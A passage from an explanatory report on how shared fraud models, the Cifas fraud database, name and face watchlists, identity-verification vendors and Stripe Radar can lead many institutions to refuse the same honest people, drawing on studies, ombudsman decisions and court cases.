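If fraud models follow the same pattern, most of the honest people who gain from one bank's better model could already have opened an account elsewhere.

### Hard cases and shared components

Some cases may be harder for every system, just as some honest applicants look riskier to every bank. Suppose three systems each get 10% of cases wrong, with an error rate of 35% on a quarter of the cases and about 1.7% on the rest. Even if the systems' mistakes are unrelated within each group, all three will be wrong on about 1.1% of cases, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected if all cases were equally hard.

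Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. Difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were around 3.5 times as error-prone as the average, which they consider extreme. In a set of facial images labelled by ten people, all three systems failed more often on images that the people disagreed about, but also failed on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Difficulty seems to explain part of the effect, but it is hard to define separately from the systems, since a case may be difficult only because every company's training data lacked similar examples.

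Replacing the software with people would not necessarily help. The same study compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Both pairs agreed more than the baseline predicts, and the dermatologists did so more strongly than the models. But the models' shared failures varied with skin tone. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

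Companies disclose little about how they build their systems, so an outside audit can't establish why their errors coincide. *Picking on the Same Person*, an earlier study with several of the same authors, studied this by training models and varying what they shared. On three datasets common in fairness research, training on shared data reliably made the models fail the same people more often, relative to the baseline. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages would understate it.

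Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In experiments, sharing one did not always make failures coincide more. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a new final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. For banks, this suggests that pooled fraud data is a more certain source of shared mistakes than a common base model, although none of these experiments involved fraud.

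### Larger comparisons of language models

Language models give researchers far more systems to compare, and the questions put to them have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a comparison of 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

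Some pairs of models behaved almost identically despite having no publicly known connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A bank that buys from two vendors to get a second opinion may not be able to tell from public information whether the second model is independent of the first.

The same researchers simulated a market with 30 jobs and 60 applicants, so the number of people left out was fixed. When all the firms used one language model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. But applying to 30 firms instead of one only roughly doubled a person's chance of getting a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when the firms ranked people at random.

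*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the forecasting errors of three language models with those of people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The average for the models was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into their training data, so leaks do not explain it. Human forecasters thus seem to differ from each other much more than the models do, whereas the dermatologists agreed more than the models did. How independent people's judgments are probably depends on the task and on how similarly they learned to do it.

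Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group fails together, because a few problems that every model fails barely affect the pairwise figures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (June 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. When Chen estimated this figure from the correlations between every pair of models, using a standard statistical method, the result was only 2.3%.

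With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong at once, and with so few problems, even a handful would matter. Still, the mathematical point holds whatever the exact rate. In the earlier example where four of five banks shared a score, the average correlation erred in the opposite direction, greatly overstating how many people all five banks refused. Measuring how many people are refused everywhere therefore requires counting them directly.

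### Mortgages and fraud scores

In finance, the available figures show how widely institutions depend on the same software. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, analysed 24.4 million US mortgage decisions by 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. Software evaluated about 16.6 million of these applications. Each year, two systems handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of those: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

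Of the 2,376 lenders that used such software, 52.6% sent more than 90% of their software-evaluated applications through a single system, and 35.9% sent more than 99%. Han's concentration index implies a 38% to 48% chance that two applications picked at random from the same year went through the same system. A borrower who tries a second lender may therefore face the same software again, though it is slightly more likely to be different.

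These figures establish a precondition for correlated exclusion. They do not show that errors coincided, because they count applications and do not follow borrowers from one lender to the next. They also do not identify which refusals were mistaken. Han, whose paper is mainly about whether lenders can reconstruct past decisions, likewise calls the concentration a precondition for many firms being exposed to the same failure.

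None of these studies measures fraud scores, account opening or shared fraud databases, and their numbers do not transfer easily to those settings. The pymetrics models refused about 42% of applicants, whereas a bank's fraud system typically flags at most 5% of honest applicants. At such low rates, almost no one would be refused everywhere if institutions decided independently, so even a small amount of sharing would make refusal everywhere many times more common than under independence.

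A direct measurement would need the same person's results at many institutions. No single bank has these, but a vendor that screens applicants for many clients may. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators consider using their investigative powers to obtain hiring vendors' records, and a financial regulator could ask fraud-scoring vendors for similar records. These would show how often several clients flagged the same person, but not whether that person was honest. Banks could test that by opening restricted accounts for a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse and seeing how many turn out to be fraudsters.

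## Shared fraud databases and watchlists

One mistaken entry in a shared fraud database can reach hundreds of institutions. Cifas publishes the rules of its database, and ombudsmen's decisions on disputed markers describe how members apply those rules, so readers can trace a marker from the refusal that prompts it to the refusals that follow.

### From a refusal to a marker

Cifas (2026) put its membership at more than 800 organisations when Companies House joined in September 2026. They include banks, retailers, insurers, telecoms companies and public bodies. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a member can search other members' cases only if it contributes its own. To file a case against someone, it must meet four conditions:

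1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of the database's case types.
4. The member has rejected the person's application, or withdrawn or ended a product, because of the fraud. This does not apply if the member has to provide the product anyway or the person has already had its full benefit.

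Because of the fourth condition, nearly every marker begins with a refusal. Filing is also compulsory once a case meets the standard, so a bank that is sure a customer committed fraud isn't supposed to close the account without filing. Both rules make the database more complete, but they also give members a reason to file in doubtful cases, since a mistaken marker harms the customer more than the member.

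The ombudsmen ask for more than suspicion. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164*, a 2026 decision about a TSB customer, the evidence should be good enough for the bank to report the person to the police with confidence. It should also point to deliberate fraud, because a customer who acted unwittingly should not get a marker. A risk score falls far short of this standard, since 69% of those flagged in the example of the million applicants were honest. The £900 payment might justify asking the care worker in Leeds some questions, but a marker would require evidence that they knowingly helped to move criminal money.

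Which? points out that the filing member does not have to tell the customer about the marker. Customers get only a general warning when they apply. Cifas's standard notice for this purpose states that a record of fraud risk may lead other organisations to refuse them services, finance or employment. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5713458*, a man who complained about Capital One said he found out about his marker through checks when he changed jobs.

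### Who is on the database

Cifas members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). The last row of the table is the total minus the three main types.

| Case type | Meaning | Cases in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | Someone uses another person's details | 242,000 | −3% |
| Facility takeover | Someone hijacks another person's account | 78,000 | +6% |
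| Misuse of facility | The genuine holder misuses an account, for example by money muling | 106,000 | +43% |
| Other types | For example, a genuine applicant gives false information | about 18,000 | |

In the first two rows, which make up 72% of the cases, the person whose details were used is usually a victim. Most of the accusations that stay on a genuine customer's record are in the other two rows, which had about 124,000 cases in 2025.

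When Which? investigated, members were adding about 70,000 misuse markers a year and the database held 375,000. That is more than five years' worth, so most markers probably stay for close to the six-year maximum. If members kept filing 106,000 a year, the total would eventually reach about 636,000.

The growth partly reflects changes in how cases are filed and reported. Cifas introduced a separate filing category for money muling, which received more than 22,000 cases in 2025, and its director of intelligence attributes the rise in cases partly to better reporting. Misuse filings may also have slowed in 2026. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 muling cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, and puts them at 30% of all misuse cases. This implies about 43,000 misuse cases in six months, compared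 with 106,000 in all of 2025.

Young people are the most exposed to the consequences. In the first half of 2026, 57% of muling cases involved people under 30, and 17% involved people under 21. A marker filed against someone aged 20 can last until they are 26, and many people start their first full-time job, rent their first home and need a phone contract in their own name between those ages.

### Two disputed markers

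In July 2024 a Mr G applied to Santander for a loan. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*, his name and several other details matched those in fraudulent applications to other firms. Santander refused the loan and filed a marker for "false identity fraud", which it said it was obliged to do. But Mr G had made the application himself, as Santander later seemed to accept.

The ombudsman, Eleanor Rippengale, understood why Santander was suspicious but objected that it had relied solely on information from third parties, without investigating whether the application was genuine. In late 2025 she ordered the bank to remove the marker and pay Mr G £200. The marker had already caused him difficulty with a remortgage.

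Santander's marker contained no evidence of its own, yet another member could easily have taken it as a new finding by a major bank. Like a second flag from the same score, it did not change the probability of fraud. The repetition was particularly misleading in Mr G's case because a victim of identity theft would also have several suspicious applications in their name at different firms.

Ms D had less success with HSBC, which had received a mortgage application in her name in 2023 with altered bank statements. Nobody disputed that the application was fraudulent. Ms D said an unregulated broker had changed the statements without her knowledge, and that she discovered the marker only after HSBC declined another application in 2024.

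In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6166928*, ombudsman Simon Pugh considered whether HSBC had met the standard when it filed the marker, and whether later evidence had removed the grounds for suspicion. He accepted that the complainant's explanation might be true, but in 2026 he declined to order the marker's removal. The payment she said had gone to the broker appeared to have gone to a lettings company, and her salary and employer details differed between documents. She could show only part of her correspondence with the broker, because the introduction had come through Snapchat, which does not keep messages, and she had lost most of the later WhatsApp messages when she changed phones.

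Pugh's decision seems reasonable on this evidence. But an honest customer deceived by a broker might have no better proof. The bank has to show good grounds for suspicion when it files a marker. After that, the customer in effect has to dispel the suspicion, possibly years later, and anyone who doesn't know about the marker has no reason to keep old messages.

### What other members do with a marker

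Members can search the database before they provide goods, services or finance, before they hire someone, and to review existing customers. According to Cifas' *Information for Consumers*, a member that finds a record must investigate further to confirm that the personal data on the application are correct, and must not simply reject the application or close the account.

This check works well for people whose identity a criminal has used, because a passport or a phone call can settle whether the new applicant is the real person. It helps the care worker much less, because confirming their name and address proves only that the marker belongs to the right person. The first bank holds the evidence on whether the £900 had anything to do with crime.

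It is also unclear how much investigation the rule requires. In a guest article for Cifas (2018), Nick White, an analyst at the software company TruNarrative, welcomed changes to the database's handbook that allowed members to decline people automatically on the basis of Cifas data. But in a 2026 decision, *DRN-6094969*, the ombudsman Janet Millington wrote that under Cifas' guidance a marker should lead to more checks and should not be a reason for automatic refusal. White and Millington could both be right if members may automate refusals once software has confirmed that the record belongs to the applicant. That would satisfy the leaflet's wording but would not check whether the accusation is true.

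LexisNexis' *How automated fraud decisioning helps car finance companies*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that Advantage Finance now automatically declines more applications that match the Cifas database. The lender handles more than a million car-finance applications a year, and its staff now review 40% fewer by hand. The software can also file new fraud cases with Cifas automatically, which helps the lender meet its duty to contribute.

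Automation can also help honest applicants. The lender wanted more precise rules partly because crude matching had sent too many good customers to manual review. The danger is combining automatic refusal with automatic filing. If a lender's system treated a match as proof of fraud and filed a new case, the lender would repeat Santander's mistake with Mr G without any employee having looked at the application.

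When an honest person with a fraud marker applies to five members of a shared database, the outcome depends heavily on how much those members differ in their treatment of the marker.

| Each member refuses | Chance that all five refuse |
|---|---|
| 60% of people with a marker, after its own checks | 8% |
| 90% of people with a marker, after its own checks | 59% |
| Everyone with a marker, automatically | 100% |

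The first two rows assume the members' checks are independent, which is optimistic if they all look at the same documents. The consumer group Which? found that some providers are more lenient than others or may offer a basic account without an overdraft.

White described a second change, which let members use Cifas data in scorecards and predictive models. A marker can then lower a score without appearing as the reason for a refusal. Mistaken markers could also distort models trained on them, and removing a marker would not correct a model already trained on it.

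### Different uses in different industries

The same marker can matter in settings very different from the one where a member filed it. Members in insurance exchange information about false claims and recorded more than 16,000 identity-fraud cases in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Recorded account takeovers most often involve mobile phone products, ahead of online shopping accounts and personal credit cards. A phone company therefore has good reason to search the database before providing a contract, but the marker it finds may concern a bank transfer.

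Recent legislation gave Companies House stronger powers to verify directors' identities, and the registrar expects the Cifas data to help it find false or stolen identities in company registrations. Identity fraud records are clearly relevant to that task. It is less obvious how the registrar should treat a director whose identity is genuine but who has a misuse marker from a bank, and the announcement does not settle this.

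Cifas keeps other kinds of record, with different limits on their use. The table combines the rules in Cifas's notices with the retention periods it gives to people who ask for a copy of their data.

| Record | Whom it concerns | Kept for | What members can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud marker | Someone a member believes committed fraud | Up to 6 years | Investigate, then possibly refuse |
| Victim marker | Someone whose identity or account a criminal misused | 13 months | Make extra identity checks |
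| Insider Threat Database record | Staff and job applicants | Up to 6 years | Possibly refuse a job |
| Payment-scam victim record | Someone at risk of being tricked into sending money | Up to 6 years | Delay payments and ask questions |
| Intelligence report | Someone whom Cifas links to likely fraud or misconduct | Usually up to 18 months | Investigate, but not use the report as the reason for a refusal |

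Credit reports show victim markers but not fraud markers, so someone who checks theirs after several refusals may find nothing wrong.

The rule for intelligence reports is the strictest, because a bank that receives one must find its own reason before refusing anyone. It is hard to say how well this works, since banks also use the reports to choose whom to examine closely, and a close look at almost any account will turn up something unusual. Still, this rule separates suspicion from grounds for refusal more clearly than the rule for markers does.

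### How many markers are wrong

Cifas told Which? that the ombudsman had overturned an "extremely low" number of its cases compared with the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. The ombudsman service's figures support this. It received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31% of such complaints, which makes about 360, or 0.09% of 409,000.

This comparison makes the database look better than it should, however. If 2022 was similar to 2025, most of the 409,000 cases concerned identity fraud and takeovers, where the real person was a victim and had much less reason to object. The figure of 360 is about 0.5% of the 70,000 misuse markers.

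Neither percentage is an error rate. The ombudsman's figures include only people who discovered the marker, complained unsuccessfully to the member that filed it, and then took the complaint further. Cifas says in its *Complaints Form* that the filing organisation resolves most disputes, and the figures exclude any markers that members remove at that stage. Some upheld complaints may also have been about something other than the marker.

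A better estimate would come from having someone other than the filing member re-examine the evidence behind a random sample of markers. Without such a review, the number of wrongly marked people is guesswork. If 1% of the misuse markers from 2025 were mistaken, about 1,060 people would be affected, and if 5% were, about 5,300 would be.

The benefits are also uncertain, though probably large. Cifas says that its products and services helped organisations prevent more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025. Its *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment*, which sets out its legal case for processing people's data, argues that fraudsters operate across industries and in volume, so sharing across industries is the best way to find them. This is plausible and consistent with the earlier test in which ten institutions caught more fraud rings when they had access to each other's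 findings.

The assessment is weaker in its treatment of the people on the database. It accepts that a record can significantly affect them, yet concludes that the interests of Cifas, its members and the public outweigh their "limited competing interests". That might be right for fraudsters, but an honest person who can't get a bank account for six years has a much stronger interest, so the case for the database depends on how many such people there are.

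### Matching a name to a list

A watchlist can flag a customer whom nobody has accused of anything. Software compares the customer's details with a list, such as people under sanctions or people named in court records, and reports any resemblance. A typical system first standardises the names, for example by removing titles and accents. It then scores how similar each pair is, perhaps by counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Turning "Catherine Stevens" into "Katherine Stephens" takes three changes. A strict threshold misses listed people whose names have several spellings, while a loose one flags more people who are not on the list.

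The expected number of false alerts is roughly

N × L × q

where N is the number of people screened, L is the number of entries on the list, and q is the chance that an unrelated person matches a given entry. Suppose a bank screens a million customers against 10,000 names and q is one in a million. It should expect 10,000 false alerts. If 100 of its customers really are on the list and the software finds them all, 99% of the alerts are wrong.

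The number of alerts per entry varies widely around this average, depending on the name. An entry with a name shared by one adult in 5,000 would produce about 200 alerts in the same bank. Communities where many people share a few surnames probably receive a disproportionate number of alerts. So do people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, because the software has to allow for all of them.

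Matching on another personal detail removes most of the false alerts. If customers' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, requiring the same date of birth cuts the 10,000 false alerts to less than one. Requiring only a birth year within one year of the listed one leaves about 500. But matching on the full date works only if the list includes it, and a newspaper report of a trial may give only a name and an age.

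Customers have the same name at every bank, so if several banks buy the same list and use the same threshold, an honest person who shares a listed name will trigger an alert at all of them. In the formula from the earlier section, r is therefore close to 1 for alerts. Whether it is as high for refusals depends on whether each bank compares the person's other details with the listed entry before it acts.

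### TransUnion and Regulatory DataCorp

American courts have dealt with name matching under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell reports about consumers. Hughes and Grizzard's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed against the screening company Regulatory DataCorp (RDC) and its parent, cites two cases about TransUnion, a large American credit bureau. TransUnion had sold lenders alerts that a customer might be on the US government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans must not do business. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Act covered these alerts and severely criticised the bureau for matching people by first and last name alone.

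In the second case, *Ramirez*, the trial court certified a class of 8,192 people whom TransUnion had wrongly linked to the same list, and a jury found that the bureau had wilfully broken the law through its matching procedures.

In 2021, the US Supreme Court narrowed that result in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, holding that only people whose alerts the bureau had sent to businesses could sue in federal court for damages over the inaccurate matching. The rest had the same false alerts in their files and were still at risk, because the alerts could have reached every lender that later ordered a report.

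RDC began in 2002 as a project of 20 large financial institutions and became part of Bureau van Dijk, a business-information company, in 2021. Jeffrey Hughes and April Grizzard allege that Capital One closed their credit cards because of RDC's reports. They also allege that RDC regularly attaches criminal records to people by name alone, uses the same procedures for every consumer, and forbids clients to tell customers that it supplied a report.

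These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint in March 2024. The case is also limited evidence about matching. Both plaintiffs had convictions from 2016, so neither claims that RDC confused them with a stranger. Their only legal claim concerns the alleged ban on disclosure.

If that allegation is true, though, it affects everyone RDC matches, rightly or wrongly. The Act gives consumers the right to dispute mistakes and to get a free copy of their file after a refusal, and it requires the bank to name the company whose report it used. A person who doesn't know RDC exists can't use these rights. Capital One's letters mentioned only adverse legal action involving someone associated with the account. Hughes and Grizzard say they learned of RDC's role by coming across an earlier lawsuit against it.

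The Act also covers ChexSystems and a similar agency, Early Warning Services. A bank that rejects an American because of a report from either agency should therefore name that agency in its refusal. A British customer with a Cifas marker is entitled to ask for an explanation, but the member that filed the marker does not have to tell the customer about it unprompted.

### Matching a face

Face matching works much like name matching. Software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for each face on a list, and raises an alert if the two are close enough. Cifas offers its members such a service, which searches the National Fraud Database for an uploaded face. The system keeps the image temporarily so that someone can check the match.

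Face matching is riskier in a shop than at a bank. A shop that checks 10,000 visitors a week against a watchlist of 1,000 suspected thieves can expect ten false alerts a week if its software wrongly matches a visitor to a given face once in a million comparisons. If five people on the list also visit that week and the software recognises all of them, two-thirds of the alerts are wrong.

Now suppose ten retailers pool lists of the same size, with no overlap. Each shop compares its visitors with 10,000 faces and gets about 100 false alerts a week. It should also recognise more thieves, but only if thieves on the other retailers' lists visit it. If they rarely do, pooling makes each alert less reliable.

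A bank can ask for a date of birth before it acts on an alert, but a security guard responding to a facial recognition alert usually has only two pictures to compare. The software selected those pictures because they look alike, so human checks are weakest in the cases that most need them. A person who closely resembles someone on a shared list may also trigger alerts at one shop after another, much as a person with a listed name does at several banks.

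### Who can correct a marker and who can correct a match

A mistaken match is an error about identity, which the customer can usually disprove on the spot. For example, a passport can show that the applicant was born 20 years after the person on the list. A mistaken marker is normally an error about conduct. In Ms D's case, everyone agreed on who she was and that the bank statements were false, and the only dispute was about what she had known.

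The institution that filed a marker usually holds most of the facts about it. It has the payment records and has usually dealt with the customer, and Cifas requires it to be able to retrieve its evidence. It can also correct a mistake for all members by removing the marker. But the customer must first appeal to this same institution, and Santander defended its marker even after it seemed to accept that Mr G's application was genuine. Cifas will review a case only after the filing member has given its final response.

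When a vendor's software wrongly matches a customer to someone on a watchlist, neither the vendor nor the bank has all the facts. The vendor knows how its software works and where its list came from but has never met the customer, while the bank has the customer's documents but may not know why the vendor reported a match. Often there is no false entry to delete, because the person on the list really did commit the crime. The bank can dismiss the alert only for itself, so the customer may have to produce the same passport at the next bank. Only the vendor can stop the alert from recurring across its clients, by recording that the customer is not the person on the list, and the customer has to know the vendor's name to ask for that.

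## Identity-verification and fraud-scoring vendors with many clients

A vendor's pass, fail or score, unlike a fraud marker, usually leaves the applicant with no record to dispute. An honest person who fails at one of the vendor's clients may or may not fail at the others, depending largely on which part of the screening went wrong.

### The steps at sign-up

Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, has more than 100 million users. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how such services check a new user in GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026). The order varies, but the usual steps are these:

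1. **Document check.** The user photographs both sides of a driving licence or other identity document. At Login.gov, software from LexisNexis then examines its security features and looks for signs of tampering.
2. **Face comparison.** Software compares a selfie with the photograph on the document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Login.gov's basic process omits this step, but ID.me, a private vendor that the US tax agency uses, includes it.
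3. **Data matching.** The service looks the person up in outside records. For Login.gov, LexisNexis checks that the details belong to a single person and that the phone number is theirs, and a motor vehicle administrators' service checks the licence data.
4. **Device and network signals.** Software records how the user touches and moves the phone, and may also look at the internet address and other accounts linked to it.
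5. **Score or decision.** The service combines the results. Someone whose details all match can still fail here because of the signals from step 4.

### Where honest people fail

An honest person has to pass every step of an identity check, so small error rates add up. If each of three steps independently lets through 95% of honest people, only 86% pass all three. The US Department of Homeland Security tested products for checking documents, comparing faces and detecting faked selfies. Only 5% of the more than 3,000 possible combinations let honest users through at least 90% of the time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025).

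The document check seems to be the weakest step. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 test of seven systems on forgeries and on genuine identity cards from Maryland and California. Four systems rejected too many genuine cards to meet the minimum standard, and five accepted too many forgeries. One rejected more than 97% of genuine cards but accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it rejected genuine cards more often than forgeries. The system that rejected the fewest genuine cards, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that in an earlier round, results also depended on which state had issued the card and which phone took the picture.

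Face comparison works much better, at least with a good product. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the 2025 test of this step used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards, but Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. A couple of systems also had trouble extracting the photograph from the card, more often for some demographic groups than for others.

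These tests took place in a laboratory. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) instead tested five complete products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones wherever they were. The researchers gave the products animal names to hide the vendors' identities.

| Product | Honest people rejected | Group differences larger than chance would explain |
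|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None found |
| Badger | 14.3% | None found |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black participants and of people with the darkest skin tones |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None found |

The true rates may be higher, because the results leave out people who gave up partway through, and those people were probably less comfortable with the technology. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, and its rejection rate was also close to the upper limit for three of the other products. But Fatima and colleagues point out that a 10% error rate has to be compared with the alternatives, which are either less convenient, such as going to an office, or easier to cheat, such as asking only for a name, birth date and social security number.

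Every participant tried all five products, so the study's data could be used to measure directly how often different vendors reject the same honest people, but the paper gives only a separate rate for each product. If the products' errors were independent, all five would reject about 0.02% of the 3,991 participants, or fewer than one person. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, all five would reject about 420 people. The true number is probably well above one, because each person used the same card and phone every time, and a worn card or a poor camera affects every product.

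None of these tests measures errors in data matching. *Common Identity Verification Failures*, a Login.gov help page, explains that people may fail if they recently changed their name, address or phone number, because the records used in the check take between a day and several months to update. The user has to notify organizations such as banks, government agencies and phone companies, then wait until enough of the records agree. Login.gov cannot override a vendor's result.

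People with thin credit files (little or no borrowing history) face a longer wait. For example, the online identity check at CMS, the federal health agency, requires a user's surname to match the records of Experian, a credit bureau, according to *Remote Identity Proofing (RIDP) Tips for Success* (CMS, 2023). Socure claims in a press release, *More than 50% of Gen Z and Legal Immigrants Report Difficulties Verifying* (PR Newswire), that 35% of Americans in Generation Z, or 22.9 million people, lack a digital financial footprint or credit history. Socure sells identity checks, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but many 19-year-olds and recent immigrants probably do have few records to match.

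Matching errors are also the most likely to recur from one client to the next. A failed selfie check may succeed on a second try in better light, but an outdated address causes the same error for every client that uses the same records until someone corrects it. In the earlier formula, r is close to 1 for those clients, although the problem may last months rather than the six years of a fraud marker.

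Clients may not know how many honest people fail a vendor's identity checks. ID.me is the only identity-verification vendor for the US tax agency's more sensitive online services. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) found that the agency had set no measurable goals for the checks and relied on ID.me's own assessments. About 70% of users passed, an improvement on about 40% under the previous system, but the other 30% include fraudsters, people who gave up and honest people who failed. ID.me's "true pass rate" excludes people who gave up and people ID.me considers highly likely to be fraudsters, so it doesn't show how many honest people fail either.

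Under its contract, the IRS pays ID.me only for users who pass, which gives the company a reason to avoid false rejections. Users can also choose a video call with an ID.me agent instead of a selfie. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS isn't sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025), ID.me's spokesperson noted that other agencies also offer only one option for proving identity. With only one option, an honest person who fails has no second vendor to try.

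### Fraud scores that draw on a network of clients

Identity checks mostly test whether a person is who they claim to be, while a network fraud score uses data from all of the vendor's clients. Stripe has published more than most vendors about how Radar does this.

Suppose a shopper mistypes a card's security code several times at an online bookshop that uses Stripe. The failed attempts add to the card's count of declined charges. When the shopper tries to buy shoes from another business an hour later, Radar can use that count in its score, even though the shoe shop has never dealt with the shopper. Past payments also become training data, so payments at one business change the model that scores payments at all of them. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's engineers study fraud attacks in detail, look for the same patterns across the network and turn them into new inputs.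 Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under a tenth of a second.

According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, there is a 92% chance that Stripe has seen a given card before, and $1.9 trillion in payments feed Radar each year. Stripe also found that training on ten times as many transactions still improved the model significantly. This pushes the market towards monoculture, because the vendor with the most clients can offer the best score, which attracts more clients. A business can be part of this without processing its payments through Stripe, since Stripe's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* describes risk signals for payments that other companies handle.

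Stripe reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Of a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would block 999 legitimate ones. Even if it caught all the fraud, half of its blocks would be mistakes. If it caught 75% of the fraud, 57% of its blocks would be mistakes.

A rate of 0.1% per payment also doesn't show how wrongful blocks are spread across people. If mistakes fell at random, someone who makes 50 such payments a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block, and could usually try again. If mistakes cluster on the same cards and devices, a few shoppers would be blocked repeatedly at different merchants, while most would rarely or never be. Stripe's own example suggests some clustering. A high number of cards used from one internet address may mean that a criminal is testing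 stolen cards, but it could also point to a student residence. Stripe acknowledges that a high number can have legitimate causes and says the model weighs it alongside the other signals.

Stripe's article does not report how often the same person is blocked repeatedly, break down errors by country or type of customer, or state how long a past decline counts against a card. It also does not explain how Stripe arrived at 0.1%. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* describes the false-positive rate as difficult to measure precisely, as it is for a bank that refuses applicants.

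Businesses can see some of the factors behind a decline, such as a mismatch between the cardholder's name and email address, and can add a rule to allow a customer. But Stripe acknowledges that moving to deep neural networks made its scores harder to explain. Its engineers have a tool that lists the exact inputs that raised or lowered a score, which Stripe planned to share with businesses. A declined shopper has to rely on the business to investigate, and an exception made by one business does not apply at others.

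### Payment foundation models and AI review agents

Fraud models traditionally use inputs that engineers choose, such as the number of declined charges in the past hour. A payment foundation model instead learns the general structure of payments from a vendor's whole network, much as a language model learns from text. It turns each payment into a list of numbers that captures how it resembles other payments, and the vendor can use that list for several tasks.

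Stripe trained such a model on tens of billions of transactions and first used it against card testing, in which criminals make thousands of small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. According to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*, the older models caught 59% of these attacks on Radar's largest users and the new one caught 97%, with no rise in false declines. The figures are Stripe's own and concern one kind of attack on large businesses. They don't show a fall in false declines, and they don't cover account opening or ordinary purchases.

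The effect on correlated exclusion is harder to predict. A better model makes fewer mistakes while catching the same amount of fraud, but if a vendor uses one foundation model for several products, a payment history that the model treats as unusual may count against the customer in all of them. The experiments described earlier suggest that this risk also depends on how fully a company retrains the shared model for each task, which outsiders generally can't see.

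Language-model agents are used later, after a score or name match has raised an alert. They can read a customer's documents, compare them with the alert, search for news about the person, and recommend clearing the alert or refusing the customer. Start-ups are selling them to compliance departments. One of these, Sphinx, raised $7.1 million to expand its agents, according to Biometric Update. Most public claims about the agents come from the companies that sell them, so their effect on false positives in practice is largely undocumented.

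AI agents that review alerts could in principle help a great deal, because most alerts are wrong and human reviewers are slow. But suppose five banks share a score that wrongly flags 19,800 of a million applicants, and reviewers at each bank clear 80% of these people. If the reviews are independent, all five banks still refuse only about six honest people. If the banks all use the same agent, and it reaches the same conclusion about a person each time, all five refuse 3,960. Each bank's own error rate is the same in both cases. Using agents from different vendors might not make the reviews much more independent, because the errors of language models are strongly correlated.

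### California's stopped benefit payments

The best-documented large-scale failure of one vendor's scores happened in California's unemployment insurance system. The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) normally receives about 40,000 new claims a week, but it averaged 500,000 a week in the first two months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The federal government also created a programme for self-employed workers, whose earnings the EDD could not check against employers' payroll records, and fraudsters soon targeted it.

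EDD staff were already examining the identity information of about 40% of claimants by hand, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. A team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged. By September 2020, the backlog had reached 1.7 million claims. On the team's recommendation, the department introduced ID.me to check new claimants.

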